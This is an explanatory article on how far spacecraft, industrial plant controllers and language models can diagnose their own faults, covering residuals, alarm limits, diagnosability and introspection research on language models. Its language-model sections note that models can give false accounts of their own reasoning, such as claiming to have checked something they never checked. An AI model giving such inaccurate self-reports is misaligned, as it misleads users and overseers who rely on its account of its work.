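# How far spacecraft, industrial controllers and language models can diagnose themselves

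## What self-diagnosis means in machines and language models

A system diagnoses itself when it detects, locates or describes its own faults or internal states. Car engines, industrial pumps and spacecraft do some of this by comparing sensor readings with expected values, then raising a flag, switching to a spare part or shutting something down. Large language models, the programs behind AI assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude, produce what looks like self-diagnosis when a user asks whether an answer is certain or why the model gave it. In both cases, a person has to decide how far to rely on the self-report, which is whatever the system outputs about its own condition as telemetry, a status flag or words.

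Spacecraft need to diagnose themselves because they are far from Earth. A radio signal takes between 3 and 22 minutes to travel between Earth and Mars, according to NASA's *What Is a Light-Day?*, and in November 2026 the Voyager 1 probe, launched in 1977, became so distant that a signal takes 24 hours each way. "It takes two days to diagnose anything with a spacecraft," its project manager, Suzanne Dodd, says in *Light-day journey* (Foust, 2026). Some faults do their damage sooner than that, so engineers give such craft fault protection, a set of on-board rules that detect trouble and trigger a prepared response. In 1999 NASA went further on the Deep Space 1 probe, flying software that inferred which part had failed.

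Voyager 1 also shows how little a protective response may explain. On 16 October 2024 the flight team sent a command to turn on a heater, and fault protection reacted by lowering the transmitter's data rate. The team learned of this two days later, when antennas on Earth could not find the signal. The craft then appeared to go silent because it had switched to a fainter transmitter that it had not used to reach Earth since 1981. NASA expected to need days or weeks to identify the underlying cause. NASA's *Voyager 1 Engineers Analyze Data Issue, Ready to Confirm Light-day* (2026) reports that on 14 November 2026 the team discovered that the probe had stopped sending science data and the engineering data that describe its own condition, though a bare carrier signal still arrived. Engineers were still looking for the cause on 27 November, and a similar fault in November 2023 had occupied them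 until the following June, as Tangermann (2026) reports in *Voyager 1 Communication Fails Right as It Hits a Full Light-Day*.

Users of language models face no such delay. They ask "are you sure?" because checking the answer themselves would take time or knowledge they lack. The reply can help them decide what to check, but it may also persuade them to skip the check even when it carries no information about whether the answer is right.

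### Fault, error and failure

A fault is a defect or abnormal condition in a part, whether or not it has yet done harm. A failure occurs when the system no longer does what its owner requires. If a pump has to keep a tank full, a worn seal inside the pump is a fault, and the tank running dry is a failure. *Terminology in the Area of Fault Management*, from the International Federation of Automatic Control, makes much the same distinction, but it reserves "failure" for a permanent loss of function and calls an intermittent loss a malfunction.

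Between the two comes the error. Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues, in *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing*, define it as the part of a system's state that may lead to a failure. While the pump stands idle, the worn seal is a dormant fault. When the motor starts, water slips back past the seal and the flow drops below its correct value, so the fault has become active and produced an error. The tank may stay full all the same, because the pump has capacity to spare, and many errors go no further than this. Self-diagnosis is most useful in that interval, when something is measurably wrong and nobody has yet run out of water. (IFAC uses "error" in another sense, for the gap between a measured or computed value and the true one.)

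Suppose the pump's controller uses a simple model that predicts a flow of 10 litres a minute at the current motor speed, but the sensor reads 8. The difference between the measured and predicted values, here minus 2, is the residual. Detection means noticing that the residual is larger than ordinary noise would explain. Isolation means working out which part is responsible. The controller cannot do this with one sensor, because a worn seal, a half-blocked pipe and a sensor that reads 20% low would all produce the same reading. A second measurement, such as the rate at which the tank fills, would at least let it distinguish a bad sensor from a real loss of flow. Identification means estimating how large the fault is and how it changes over time, for instance whether the seal loses 1% of the flow in a year or in a day. Each step needs more evidence than the one before, and a warning light usually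 indicates only detection.

### What is inside a language model

A language model handles text as tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and writes by repeatedly predicting the next token. Each token enters the model as a long list of numbers and passes through a stack of layers. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu et al., 2026) describes the usual design, in which every layer reads the list and adds its output to it. One part of the layer moves information between token positions, and another transforms each position separately. The numbers the model computes along the way are its activations. They change with every input, unlike the model's weights, which are set in training and normally stay fixed while the model answers.

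Activations come without labels. To read them, researchers often use a probe, a small classifier that they train to predict some property of the text from the activations alone. Aoki, Takatsuki and colleagues (2026), in *In-Context Neurofeedback*, trained probes of the commonest kind, which compute

p = 1 / (1 + e^−(w·h + b))

where h is the list of activations, w and b are numbers that the probe learns, and p is the estimated probability that, say, a sentence is positive in tone. Their probes were right 73.1% of the time on average, so a probe is itself a fallible gauge. Even an accurate one shows only that the information is present in the activations, and leaves open whether the model uses it.

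Language models are usually pretrained on a very large body of text and then post-trained to shape how they respond, including which instructions they follow, what they refuse and how they talk about themselves. Post-training alone can change a model's self-reports. Lindsey (2026), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, compared versions of Anthropic's Claude that shared the same pretrained base. Some older production versions were reluctant to take part in exercises about their internal states, and variants whose post-training discouraged refusals did better. A model that declines to describe its state may therefore be showing a habit from post-training rather than a lack of ability.

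### Four things a model can report

A user can ask a model whether its answer is right, how it tends to behave, why it gave an answer, or what is in its activations, and the correct reply to each question depends on a different kind of fact.

A model's answer has to be checked against something outside the model, such as an answer key, a test run or the world. Checking the model's stated confidence takes many answers, because claims made with 80% confidence should be wrong one time in five. The second check measures calibration, which is how closely the model's stated confidence matches how often it is right.

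A model's report about its behaviour, such as "I tend to take risks", is a claim about frequency, which researchers can check by running the model many times and counting how often it takes risks. *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic* (2026) recounts an experiment in which Betley and colleagues fine-tuned models (trained them further on a narrow set of examples) until they made risk-seeking choices. The models could then describe this tendency when asked.

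Answers to the question "why?" are the hardest to check. A true answer would name the input features and computational steps that would have changed the output if they had been different, and ordinarily nobody knows which those are. Lindsey notes that models can misdescribe even the way they do calculations. *Can LLMs Introspect?* (Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel, 2026) summarises an experiment in which Plunkett and colleagues built a case with a known answer. They fine-tuned models to give randomly generated importance weights to the features in a classification problem, then asked the models for the weights, and the replies were accurate. Because the weights were random, a model could not have guessed them from general knowledge about how people choose. But as Plunkett and colleagues point out, the models may have drawn on stored knowledge of their own habits without observing the decision as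 it happened.

When a language model reports on its own activations, researchers can check the report against the numbers they record. They also have to establish what those numbers mean, either with a probe or by planting a known concept in the activations, a method called concept injection. Of a model's self-reports, these come closest to a machine's sensor readings, and they are the hardest for an ordinary user to check.

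Success at one of these is weak evidence of success at the others. A model could state well-calibrated confidence in its arithmetic and still give a false account of how it adds.

### Privileged access

Aoki and colleagues describe privileged access as information a system has about itself that an outside observer of its inputs and outputs lacks. Their example is hunger, which people know directly in themselves but others must infer from expressions, words or measurements. For a language model, they require that the model can recover the quantity in question because its internal states encode it, and that an observer who sees only the input and output text cannot reliably do so.

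*Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI* (Song, Lederman and colleagues, 2025) also takes computation into account. It says a model introspects when it learns about its internal states by a process more reliable than any that a third party could run with the same computation or less. The paper responds to *Does It Make Sense to Speak of Introspection in Large Language Models?* (Comsa and Shanahan, 2025), which proposed a "lightweight" definition that requires only an accurate description of an internal state and a causal path from the state to the description. Song and colleagues object with an example in which an experimenter takes a sleeping man's temperature and shows him the thermometer when he wakes. He accurately reports a fever, and the fever caused his report, but anyone in the room could have read the same number.

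Their experiment used a different kind of temperature, the setting that controls how randomly a model chooses each token. Four models from the GPT-4 and Gemini families wrote a sentence about elephants, unicorns or murlocs (creatures from a video game) and then judged whether their own setting was high or low. Whatever the real setting, they nearly always answered high after a request for a "crazy" sentence and low after a request for a "factual" one. Models judging another model's sentence did as well as the model that had written it, and neither did better than guessing. The models date from mid-2025, so the numbers are dated. The comparison with an outside judge is still useful because it tests whether asking the model adds anything that a second model couldn't infer from the transcript. Barez and colleagues conclude from the wider literature that privileged access is possible for certain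 tasks under favourable conditions, but is neither universal nor reliable.

A self-report can also be accurate without being caused by the state it describes. A model that calls itself "a transformer-based language model" is correct, but Lindsey observes that it may say so only because it learned the phrase in training, without inspecting its architecture. Introspection, in the sense most useful here, requires both that the report is accurate and that the state it describes caused it. Lindsey also requires that the state influence the report inside the model, not through text the model has already written, and that the model represent the fact about its own state before putting it into words. Lindsey's experiments offer only indirect evidence on this last condition.

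Singh and colleagues go further, arguing that privileged access is necessary for introspection but not sufficient. They imagine a rule that prints "my activations were altered" whenever the activations exceed a certain size. Such a rule could detect tampering reliably without monitoring its own state in any richer sense. This seems right as an objection to claims about machine self-awareness, but it matters less to someone who only wants a dependable alarm. Plant operators depend every day on pump controllers that do the same thing with a residual. The practical worry is that the rule checks only size, so it will fire at anything that makes the activations large, whether or not there was tampering.

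### Who wrote the self-description

An engineer put the pump's expected flow of 10 litres a minute, or an equation that yields it, into the controller's model. De Kleer and Kurien describe the general method in *Fundamentals of Model-Based Diagnosis*. Engineers encode how each device behaves, and software looks for faults that would reconcile the encoded behaviour with the observations. Some early AI programs could be inspected in a similar way. MYCIN, a medical expert system of the 1970s, ran on explicit rules. Barez and colleagues contrast such systems, which can display the rule they executed, with language models, whose computation has no such readable form.

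A language model learns to describe itself from text in which people talk about doubt, motives and reasoning. Lindsey points out that this text includes demonstrations of introspection, enough for a model to sound introspective whether or not it is. Post-training then adds other habits. A model can therefore write "I was unsure of the date, so I checked it" when it checked nothing. The main difference from machines is that a pump's self-description started as an engineer's description of its mechanism, while a language model's self-description and mechanism have separate origins. Experiments have to test whether the two agree, separately for each kind of report.

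Diagnostic models written by engineers can also go wrong. Voyager 1's fault protection had a sensible rule for power shortages, which was to turn off systems the craft could fly without. By October 2024 few of those systems were left, and NASA later explained that turning on a heater had led the rule to shut off the main transmitter. The engineers could look up the rule and see why this had happened, but a developer who gets a strange self-report from a language model has no equivalent written rule to check.

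### How much an alarm or a silence is worth

Even a good detector can mislead a reader who ignores how common the fault is. Suppose that a fault is present in 1 of every 100 checks. The detector catches 90% of faults, and in 5% of healthy checks it raises a false alarm, reporting a fault where there is none. Over 10,000 checks the counts come out like this:

| | Alarm | No alarm | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
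| Fault present | 90 | 10 | 100 |
| No fault | 495 | 9,405 | 9,900 |
| Total | 585 | 9,415 | 10,000 |

Only 90 of the 585 alarms are real, about 15%. Bayes' rule, which model-based diagnosis also uses to rank possible faults, gives the same figure directly:

P(fault | alarm) = (0.90 × 0.01) / (0.90 × 0.01 + 0.05 × 0.99) ≈ 0.15

A quiet check is more reliable than an alarm. Only 10 of the 9,415 quiet checks missed a fault, or about 0.1%. The alarm is still useful, since it raises the estimated probability of a fault fifteenfold, to 15%. That may well justify switching to a spare pump while someone inspects the first one, but not scrapping the first one. A second alarm from an independent detector of the same quality would raise the probability to about 77%, though one that relies on the same faulty sensor might add nothing.

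If the same detector is used on a language model that gets 30 of every 100 answers wrong, a warning is right about 89% of the time. An answer without a warning still has a 4% chance of being wrong, about forty times the chance that a pump without a warning has a worn seal. The detector works equally well in both cases, but wrong answers are far more common than worn seals. To interpret a warning or its absence, a reader needs to know how often the fault occurs, how often the system reports it when it does, and how often the system reports a fault that is not there. Maintenance records and bench tests can supply these numbers for a pump, but someone who reads "I'm confident in this answer" seldom has any of them for the kind of question they asked.

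## Checking whether the measurements can reveal a fault

If a fault doesn't affect any measurement, a detector can only guess whether it is present. Before choosing a diagnosis method, engineers therefore have to check whether the fault would affect the sensor readings, and whether they could distinguish that effect from noise and from the effects of other faults.

Process plants are useful examples here because their physics is simple and their faults are familiar. *Probabilistic Machine Learning for Uncertainty-Aware Diagnosis of Industrial Systems* (2025) uses a classic test case from the field, in which a pump fills an upper tank that drains into a lower one. The pump, the level and flow sensors and the pipes can all develop faults. A single tank is enough to show the principle.

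### A residual from a water tank

Suppose the tank has straight sides and a base of 1 square metre, with one flow meter on the inlet and another on the outlet. Whatever flows in and does not flow out has to raise the level, so

A · dh/dt = q_in − q_out

where A is the area of the base, h is the level and the q's are the flows. With 10 litres a minute coming in and 6 going out, the level should rise by 4 mm a minute, or 40 mm in ten minutes. If the level sensor shows a rise of only 30 mm, the residual is −10 mm. A leak of 1 litre a minute would explain it. So would an inlet meter that reads 1 litre a minute too high, an outlet meter that reads 1 litre a minute too low, or a level sensor that drifts downwards by 1 mm a minute.

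Some faults do not change this residual. If both flow meters read 1 litre a minute too high, the errors cancel and the residual stays at zero. It also stays at zero when the inlet pipe is half blocked, because the inlet meter records the reduced flow and the level changes to match. To detect the blockage, engineers need another equation, such as one that predicts the inflow from the pump speed.

Using both equations also makes it possible to partly isolate the fault. A blockage violates only the pump equation, a leak from the tank violates only the tank equation, and a faulty inlet meter violates both. A leak still looks the same as a faulty outlet meter. Larger plants use many such residuals, each built from a different subset of the equations and sensors, so that different faults leave different patterns.

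### Why two sensors detect and three isolate

If two level sensors on the same tank read 2.00 m and 2.10 m, at least one is wrong, but the readings do not show which. If a third sensor reads 2.01 m, a fault in the 2.10 m sensor alone would explain the disagreement, because the other two agree to within a centimetre. This reasoning assumes that only one sensor is faulty. If the two that agree share a power supply, and a drop in its voltage has shifted both readings, a majority vote would reject the only good sensor.

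A model can substitute for the extra sensor. *Sensor Diagnosis for Fuel and Emissions Monitoring in Heavy-Duty Diesel Vehicles* (2026) includes a test of this on simulated data from a jet engine with 14 sensors. Models fitted to data from healthy engines predicted each sensor's reading from the other 13 and from four operating variables. The test data contained 10,707 rows (sets of simultaneous readings) in which one sensor was drifting or had jumped. The method raised an alarm on 36.9% of these rows and named the right sensor in 89.4% of those alarms, so it detected and located the fault in only about a third of the faulty rows. This is partly because the rows include the start of each drift, when the error is still tiny. Even so, the 89.4% figure would mislead a buyer who did not also know the detection rate.

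### How feedback hides a biased sensor

Most process sensors feed a controller, whose corrections can hide a sensor fault. Suppose a controller holds the level in the tank at 2.00 m by adjusting the inflow, and the level sensor begins to read 10 cm too high. The reading jumps to 2.10 m, the controller cuts the inflow, and the level falls until the reading returns to 2.00 m. The true level is now 1.90 m. In general, if the sensor reads y = h + b, where h is the true level and b is the sensor's bias, a controller that drives y to its target leaves the true level at the target minus b. An alarm that compares the reading with the target can detect only the initial jump. If the bias grows slowly, the controller keeps the reading near the target throughout, so there is no jump to detect.

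The fault may still affect other measurements. If the tank drains by gravity, the outflow is proportional to the square root of the level, so a tank that should pass 10 litres a minute passes about 9.75. Comparing the flow with the indicated level would give a residual of 2.5%, which is too small for a flow meter accurate to 3% to detect reliably. If a second pump draws water out at a fixed rate instead, even this discrepancy disappears once the level has settled.

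Feedback can also spread the effects of a fault to healthy parts. *A fault diagnosis benchmark of technical systems with incomplete data* (Jung, Frisk and colleagues, 2025) describes this in a car engine. The control unit uses a faulty sensor reading to regulate the engine, which changes how the engine runs, so the readings from healthy sensors change too.

### Where to set the alarm limit

Even if a fault shifts a residual, the shift must still be distinguishable from noise. Suppose the healthy residual has Gaussian noise with mean zero and standard deviation σ (sigma), successive samples are independent, and the monitor checks once a second and raises an alarm beyond 3σ in either direction. Each check of a healthy residual then has a 0.0027 probability of raising a false alarm, so 3,600 checks an hour produce 9.7 false alarms on average.

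A fault that shifts the residual by 2σ needs another 1σ of noise to cross the limit, which happens in about 16% of samples. A 5σ shift escapes only when noise pulls the residual back by more than 2σ, so the monitor catches it in about 98% of samples. Raising the limit buys quiet at the expense of small faults:

| Alarm limit | False alarms per hour | 2σ shift caught, per sample | 5σ shift caught, per sample |
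|---|---|---|---|
| 3σ | 9.7 | 16% | 98% |
| 4σ | 0.23 | 2.3% | 84% |
| 5σ | 0.002 | 0.13% | 50% |

Both kinds of error have caused serious problems. The Space Shuttle's main engines had limits, known as redlines, on quantities such as turbopump speed and combustion chamber pressure. *The DX Competition 2025 and Its Benchmarks* (Pill, Jung and colleagues) says that the redlines worked well for most component faults, but that faulty sensors could shut down a healthy engine and some component faults could go undetected. It cites the launch abort of flight STS-51-F as one result of faulty sensors.

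A single limit does not account for how alarms cluster over time. Noise crosses the 3σ limit about ten times an hour, while a lasting 2σ shift crosses it nine or ten times a minute. The simplest way to use this difference is to require persistence, such as three crossings in a row, before raising an alarm. False alarms then fall to about one every 19 months. Detecting a 5σ fault takes about three seconds instead of one, a delay that would matter in few plants, but detecting a 2σ fault takes about five minutes on average instead of six seconds.

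Summing the deviations does better on small faults. Engineers keep a running total,

S_new = max(0, S_old + r/σ − 1)

where r is the latest residual, and they keep a second total for negative shifts. In a healthy system the "− 1" keeps pulling the total back to zero. A 2σ shift adds about 1 a second on balance. If the alarm goes off when either total passes 8.5, it does so about nine seconds after a 2σ fault begins, and gives a false alarm roughly once in two years. A shift of half a sigma takes around nine hours to detect, because the total grows only when noise happens to help.

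These figures depend on the noise being independent from one second to the next. A model that is slightly wrong on cold days produces an error that lasts all day, and a persistence rule or a running total will flag it as a fault. The number of false alarms may then depend more on the model's errors than on the sensor noise.

### Diagnosability and the twin-plant test

For a machine with hundreds of parts, engineers want a guarantee that covers every sequence of events that could occur. Sampath and colleagues gave such a guarantee an exact definition in 1995, under the name diagnosability. Their definition treats the behaviour of a system as a set of possible runs. Each run is a sequence of events, some of which leave a record (a command, a switch closing) and some of which do not (a valve sticking). Let P(w) be what remains of a run w after deleting the unrecorded events. A fault f is diagnosable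 if there is a number n such that

for every run s that ends in f, and every continuation t of s with at least n events, every run w with P(w) = P(st) contains f.

For some faults, there is a number n such that once n events have followed the fault, every run that fits the record includes it. An observer with a perfect model and unlimited computing time could then be certain that the fault had occurred. No such n exists if some healthy run keeps producing the same record as a faulty one, however long the observer waits.

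*Formal Verification of Diagnosability via Symbolic Model Checking*, by Cimatti, Pecheur and Cavada, illustrates the problem with two valves on a rocket vehicle. A spring holds the main valve of an engine feed line shut until a small electric valve lets in gas that pushes the main valve open. The main valve has two position sensors, and the small valve has none. If the controller sends "open" and the sensors do not register an open valve, either valve could be stuck, or both sensors could be faulty.

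Cimatti and colleagues search for such cases systematically by building a twin plant from two copies of the system's model. Both copies receive the same commands, and their sensor outputs must match at every step, but their hidden states may differ. A program then looks for a sequence of steps that leaves one copy faulty and the other healthy. If it finds one, the two runs form a critical pair, which no diagnosis software could tell apart at that point. Cimatti and colleagues prove that a fault is diagnosable, in the sense they test, exactly when no critical pair exists.

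Suppose the main valve is stuck shut in one copy and healthy in the other. Until someone operates the valve, both copies output "closed" and the program keeps the pair. After an "open" command, the healthy copy outputs "open" while the faulty one still outputs "closed", so the program discards the pair. The fault is therefore detectable, but only once someone uses the valve. Now suppose the main valve is stuck shut in one copy and the small valve is stuck shut in the other. Both copies output "closed" after every command, so the existing sensors can't distinguish the two faults, but a position sensor on the small valve could.

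Cimatti and colleagues test whether a diagnosis is possible at a given moment, with no allowance for delay. The 1995 definition allows a brief ambiguity, so the search has to find two runs that can keep matching forever after the fault. In a model with finitely many states, this means finding a loop.

Almost any guarantee that a fault can be diagnosed would fail if nobody operated the valve, so Cimatti and colleagues let engineers restrict the search to a stated context, such as runs in which the controller opens and closes the small valve at least once. Anyone who relies on a claim that a fault is diagnosable needs to know that context and whether the machine will be operated that way.

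They tried the method on a model of the propulsion system of the X-34, an experimental NASA rocket plane. Livingstone, the diagnosis software that flew on Deep Space 1, used the model, which had about 800 variables. One family of search programs gave no answer after 24 hours, while another solved every problem in under two seconds. The work also exposed a missing statement in the model, even though the model had already been tested repeatedly. The omission points to the method's main limit, which is that the proof covers only the model and would not account for a leak path that nobody wrote into it.

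The twin-plant test also considers only whether a state can produce a given reading, not how likely it is to do so. In *Analysis of Built-In Self-Tests for Electronic Control Units*, Przytula, Allen and colleagues instead assign each test a probability of missing a fault and a probability of a false alarm. They applied this to the unit that controls the height of a forage harvester's cutting head, where 22 built-in observations had to cover 47 components. Some faults were easy to identify, but others were ambiguous or nearly undetectable. Such ambiguity costs money because mechanics replace many control units that later turn out to have no defect. Przytula and colleagues then estimated the costs and savings of further tests, and by their estimate all but one of the proposed additions were worthwhile.

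### Acting to tell faults apart

Engineers can also distinguish faults that produce the same readings by operating the system so that the readings differ, which is called active diagnosis. In the tank with the −10 mm residual, an operator could shut the inlet and outlet valves for ten minutes. If a flow meter was at fault, the level reading will stay constant. If the reading falls by another 10 mm, the cause is either a leak or a drifting level sensor. To separate those two, the operator could refill the tank until a float switch at a known height trips, then compare that height with the level reading. This comparison would also reveal the bias that the feedback controller had hidden.

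Such tests interrupt production, and they depend on parts that may be faulty. An outlet valve that does not close fully would look like a leak in the tank. Choosing and ordering the actions is therefore a planning problem. *Applying Active Diagnosis to Space Systems by On-Board Control Procedures* (2019) describes software that generates such plans and refines the diagnosis after each step. Its test case was a satellite data network in which up to six instruments send data through routers to a memory unit. The plans ran as on-board procedures on a physical test bench built by Thales Alenia Space, and the paper reports that they were effective.

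### Results from an engine diagnosis competition

The LiU-ICE benchmark, from Linköping University in Sweden, shows how well current methods do on a real machine. It uses a four-cylinder Volvo engine on a test bench, with eight sensor signals and two control signals recorded 20 times a second. The organisers introduce one of four faults about two minutes into a run of roughly half an hour. Three are sensor faults: the control unit multiplies a pressure or airflow reading by a constant, making it between 20% too low and 15% too high. The fourth is a leak through a 4 mm or 6 mm opening in the intake manifold, which carries air to the cylinders.

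Jung and colleagues evaluated six entries from a 2024 contest. Entrants had data from one healthy run and seven faulty runs to learn from, and the organisers tested the entries on fault sizes that were not in that data. In the table, the false-alarm rate is the share of healthy samples that triggered an alarm, and isolation is how often an entry ranked the true fault first after correctly detecting a fault.

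| Entry | False alarms | Detection | Isolation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7.8% | 87.3% | 50.1% |
| 2 | 0.0% | 83.1% | 85.5% |
| 3 | 41.6% | 84.5% | 48.8% |
| 4 | 0.1% | 97.2% | 68.0% |
| 5 | 69.5% | 87.4% | 37.2% |
| 6 | 63.8% | 78.6% | 42.3% |

The entries had fairly similar detection rates but differed far more in false alarms and fault isolation. Three of the six raised alarms on more than 40% of healthy samples. Jung and colleagues think the likely cause was changes in the surrounding air pressure and temperature between runs, since the entrants had little data from which to learn their effects.

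The 2025 competition tested entries on a different pattern of driving. *Data-Driven Fault Detection and Isolation Enhanced with System Structural Relationships*, by Coursey, Diaz-Gonzalez and colleagues, describes the winning entry. The entry used a neural network trained to reproduce healthy readings, and treated a large reproduction error as a sign of a fault. A persistence filter flagged a fault once 80% of the samples in the last seven seconds looked abnormal, and the flag stayed on from that point. Four smaller networks then produced residuals, which a classifier used to estimate the probability of each fault.

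On the data supplied to entrants, this system detected faults in 87% of faulty samples with no false alarms, and gave the true fault an average probability of 73.8%. These figures overstate the system's accuracy, because Coursey and colleagues had tuned the detector on most of the same runs and trained the classifier on all the faulty ones. The filter was also slow to detect subtle faults. It took about 24 minutes to report the 4 mm leak, and the classifier then rated a faulty airflow sensor as at least as likely as a leak.

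On the organisers' unseen city-driving data, which contained no leaks, detection rose to 100% and the average probability given to the true fault was 66.2%. But the false-alarm rate rose from zero to 52.6%, and it was 91.3% on a run with no fault. The network had learned one style of driving as healthy and treated another as a fault. Because the filter never reset, one early mistake kept the alarm on for the rest of the run. This also inflated the detection rate, since any run in which the alarm went off before the fault occurred counted as perfect detection.

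The entry still won with 71.2%, against 60.5% for second place. The score is the average of the detection rate, the isolation figure and one minus the false-alarm rate, so a system that raised an alarm on every sample would have scored about 55% with the same isolation figure. The scoring also rewarded overconfidence, so Coursey and colleagues had their system assign 100% to its leading candidate. The confidence it reported therefore did not indicate how often it was right.

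There is much less evidence on unknown faults. All six of the 2024 entries could answer "unknown", which Jung and colleagues consider better than naming the wrong part. Entry 4 tended to give either the correct fault or "unknown". But the test faults were new sizes of the four familiar types, so "unknown" was never the correct answer. The 2025 winner answered "unknown" only when none of the four known faults had a probability above 35%. It would probably have labeled a new fault as a familiar one if the two were similar. Coursey and colleagues leave testing on new fault types to future work.

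*Open-Set Fault Diagnosis in Multimode Processes via Fine-Grained Deep Feature Representation* (2025) describes a method that labels a sample unknown when it lies far from every cluster of known data. In one task on a process-control rig at Wuhan University of Technology, two methods recognised all the unknown faults. The known data in that task came from two healthy operating modes, so the methods had to tell a fault from normal running, which is easier than telling a new fault from a familiar one.

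LUMEN, a rocket-engine benchmark in the 2025 competition, is a harder test. Its organisers give entrants a simulator, then evaluate them on a slightly different one with undisclosed faults. Pill and colleagues describe the design but give no results. The organisers left LUMEN out of the 2026 competition while they prepared new data and a simulator for 2027 (Pill, 2026, *DXC'26*).

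## Working out which part has failed from a model of the system

Entrants in the engine competition had recordings of faulty runs to learn from. Spacecraft engineers rarely have such recordings, because many of their parts are one of a kind and nobody has seen them fail. But they know from the design how each part should behave and what it connects to. Model-based diagnosis uses that knowledge to work backwards from an abnormal reading to the parts that could have caused it.

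The standard version, consistency-based diagnosis, took shape in two papers published together in 1987. *A Theory of Diagnosis from First Principles* (Reiter, 1987) gives it an exact logical definition. *Diagnosing Multiple Faults* (de Kleer and Williams, 1987), written independently, describes a program that uses much the same ideas and adds probabilities.

### Conflicts and diagnoses

Reiter starts with a system description (SD), a list of components and a set of observations (OBS). The system description states how the components connect and how each behaves when healthy. For a multiplier, it contains the rule

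if m is a multiplier and m is not abnormal, then out(m) = in1(m) × in2(m).

The rule leaves open what an abnormal multiplier does, so engineers can write it without knowing how multipliers break.

If the observations contradict the assumption that every component is healthy, something is faulty. A conflict is a set of components that cannot all be healthy, given the description and the observations. A diagnosis is a set Δ (delta) of components for which

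SD, OBS and "every component outside Δ is healthy" are consistent,

and for which no smaller part of Δ would do. "Minimal" therefore means that the set contains nothing superfluous. A diagnosis with two components can be minimal even when another has only one.

Each conflict contains at least one faulty component, so a diagnosis must include at least one component from every conflict. Mathematicians call such a set a hitting set. Reiter proved that the diagnoses are exactly the minimal hitting sets of the conflicts, and *How should I compute my candidates?* (2022) still builds on this result.

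### Three multipliers and two adders

Both 1987 papers use the same small circuit. Its five inputs are A = 3, B = 2, C = 2, D = 3 and E = 3, and its healthy behaviour is as follows:

| Component | Calculation | Healthy output |
|---|---|---|
| M1 | A × C | X = 6 |
| M2 | B × D | Y = 6 |
| M3 | C × E | Z = 6 |
| A1 | X + Y | F = 12 |
| A2 | Y + Z | G = 12 |

An engineer measures the two final outputs and finds F = 10 and G = 12.

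If M1, M2 and A1 were all healthy, F would be 12. It is 10, so {M1, M2, A1} is the first conflict.

The second uses the correct output, G. If M3 is healthy, Z is 6. If A2 is also healthy, Y must be 6, because A2 added Y to 6 and got 12. If M1 is healthy, X is 6 as well, and a healthy A1 would then output 12. So {M1, M3, A1, A2} is a conflict too. M2 is not in this set because Y is calculated from G, without assuming that M2 is healthy.

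The diagnoses follow in two steps. To explain the first conflict alone, any one of M1, M2 and A1 would be enough. M1 and A1 also belong to the second conflict, so they stand. M2 does not, so it needs a partner from the second conflict. Pairing it with M1 or A1 would be superfluous, since each of those explains everything by itself, which leaves M3 and A2. The four minimal diagnoses are {M1}, {A1}, {M2, M3} and {M2, A2}, and each implies particular values inside the circuit:

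| Diagnosis | What has gone wrong | X | Y | Z |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| {M1} | M1 outputs 4 | 4 | 6 | 6 |
| {A1} | A1 adds 6 and 6 and outputs 10 | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| {M2, M3} | M2 outputs 4 and M3 outputs 8 | 6 | 4 | 8 |
| {M2, A2} | M2 outputs 4, and A2 adds 4 and 6 and outputs 12 | 6 | 4 | 6 |

M2 cannot be the only faulty component, because its error would have made G wrong too. But the correct value of G does not prove that M3 or A2 is healthy, since two errors can cancel. Five components allow 32 combinations of healthy and faulty, and 27 of them still fit the readings. The four minimal diagnoses compactly describe those 27, because adding faults to any of the four gives another combination that fits.

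### Which diagnosis is likeliest, and what to measure next

Suppose that each component has a 1% chance of being faulty, that faults occur independently, and that the readings are equally likely under each of the four diagnoses. The prior probability of {M1} is 0.01 × 0.99⁴, and that of {M2, M3} is 0.01² × 0.99³. A single fault is therefore 99 times as likely as a pair, so

P({M1}) = 99 / (99 + 99 + 1 + 1) = 49.5%.

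{A1} gets the same probability, and each pair gets 0.5%. De Kleer and Williams get 47.8% for each single fault because they also count the larger combinations, such as a faulty M1 together with a faulty M3 that has no visible effect.

Treating the readings as equally likely overstates the probability of the pairs, because a pair needs two wrong values that happen to cancel. If a faulty component outputs any of 16 values with equal probability, the probability of each pair drops to about 0.03%. The independence assumption has the opposite effect if M2 and M3 share a power supply that can disturb both, since {M2, M3} may then be about as likely as a single fault.

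The best next measurement is X. {M1} implies that X is 4 and the other three diagnoses imply that it is 6, so the reading will split the probability almost in half. Y and Z are 6 under both of the leading diagnoses and would probably reveal nothing new. De Kleer and Williams make this precise with entropy,

H = −Σ p log₂ p,

which is low when one diagnosis has nearly all the probability. They choose the measurement that leaves the lowest entropy on average. Here H starts at 1.08 bits. Measuring X brings it down to an expected 0.08, while measuring Y or Z leaves it at 1.00 or 1.04. Their program looks only one measurement ahead, because comparing whole sequences of measurements would take too much computing.

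If X turns out to be 4, M1 is faulty. If X is 6, the probability of {A1} rises to 98%, or 94.2% on the fuller count. De Kleer and Williams show that such a high probability can still mislead, using a worked example in which A1 is healthy and the faults are in M2 and A2. They suggest that diagnosis might stop once a candidate reaches about 90%, with a higher threshold where mistakes are more serious. An engineer who stopped at 90% here would have replaced a working adder. Two further measurements, Y = 4 and Z = 6, raise the probability of the true pair to 97.0%. A candidate with a probability of 94.2% should be wrong about one time in 17, so A1 being healthy doesn't mean the figure was miscalculated.

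A measurement can also eliminate every diagnosis on the list. In Reiter's example, if the engineer measured Y first and found 5, that value would be inconsistent with all four diagnoses. Four new ones would replace them, each with three faulty components.

### What Livingstone adds

The circuit has no memory and takes no commands. A spacecraft valve may be open because of a command sent an hour ago, and it may stick when the next one arrives. Livingstone, the Deep Space 1 software, extends the method to such equipment. *A Model-based Approach to Reactive Self-Configuring Systems* (Williams and Nayak, 1996) describes how Livingstone represents each component as a set of modes with transitions between them. For example, a valve driver relays commands to a valve. When the driver is on, it passes on any "open" command it receives, and when it is off, it sends nothing. An "on" command switches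 it from off to on, unless a failure transition occurs instead. Each failure transition has a probability.

At each step, Livingstone looks for a choice of one transition per component that agrees with the commands and the sensor readings, and it looks for the most probable choices first. By Bayes' rule,

P(transitions | readings) ∝ P(readings | transitions) × P(transitions).

The first factor on the right is 0 if the transitions contradict the readings and 1 if they imply them. If the transitions allow the readings but don't imply them, the factor is between 0 and 1, and Williams and Nayak say that estimating it is difficult and needs more research.

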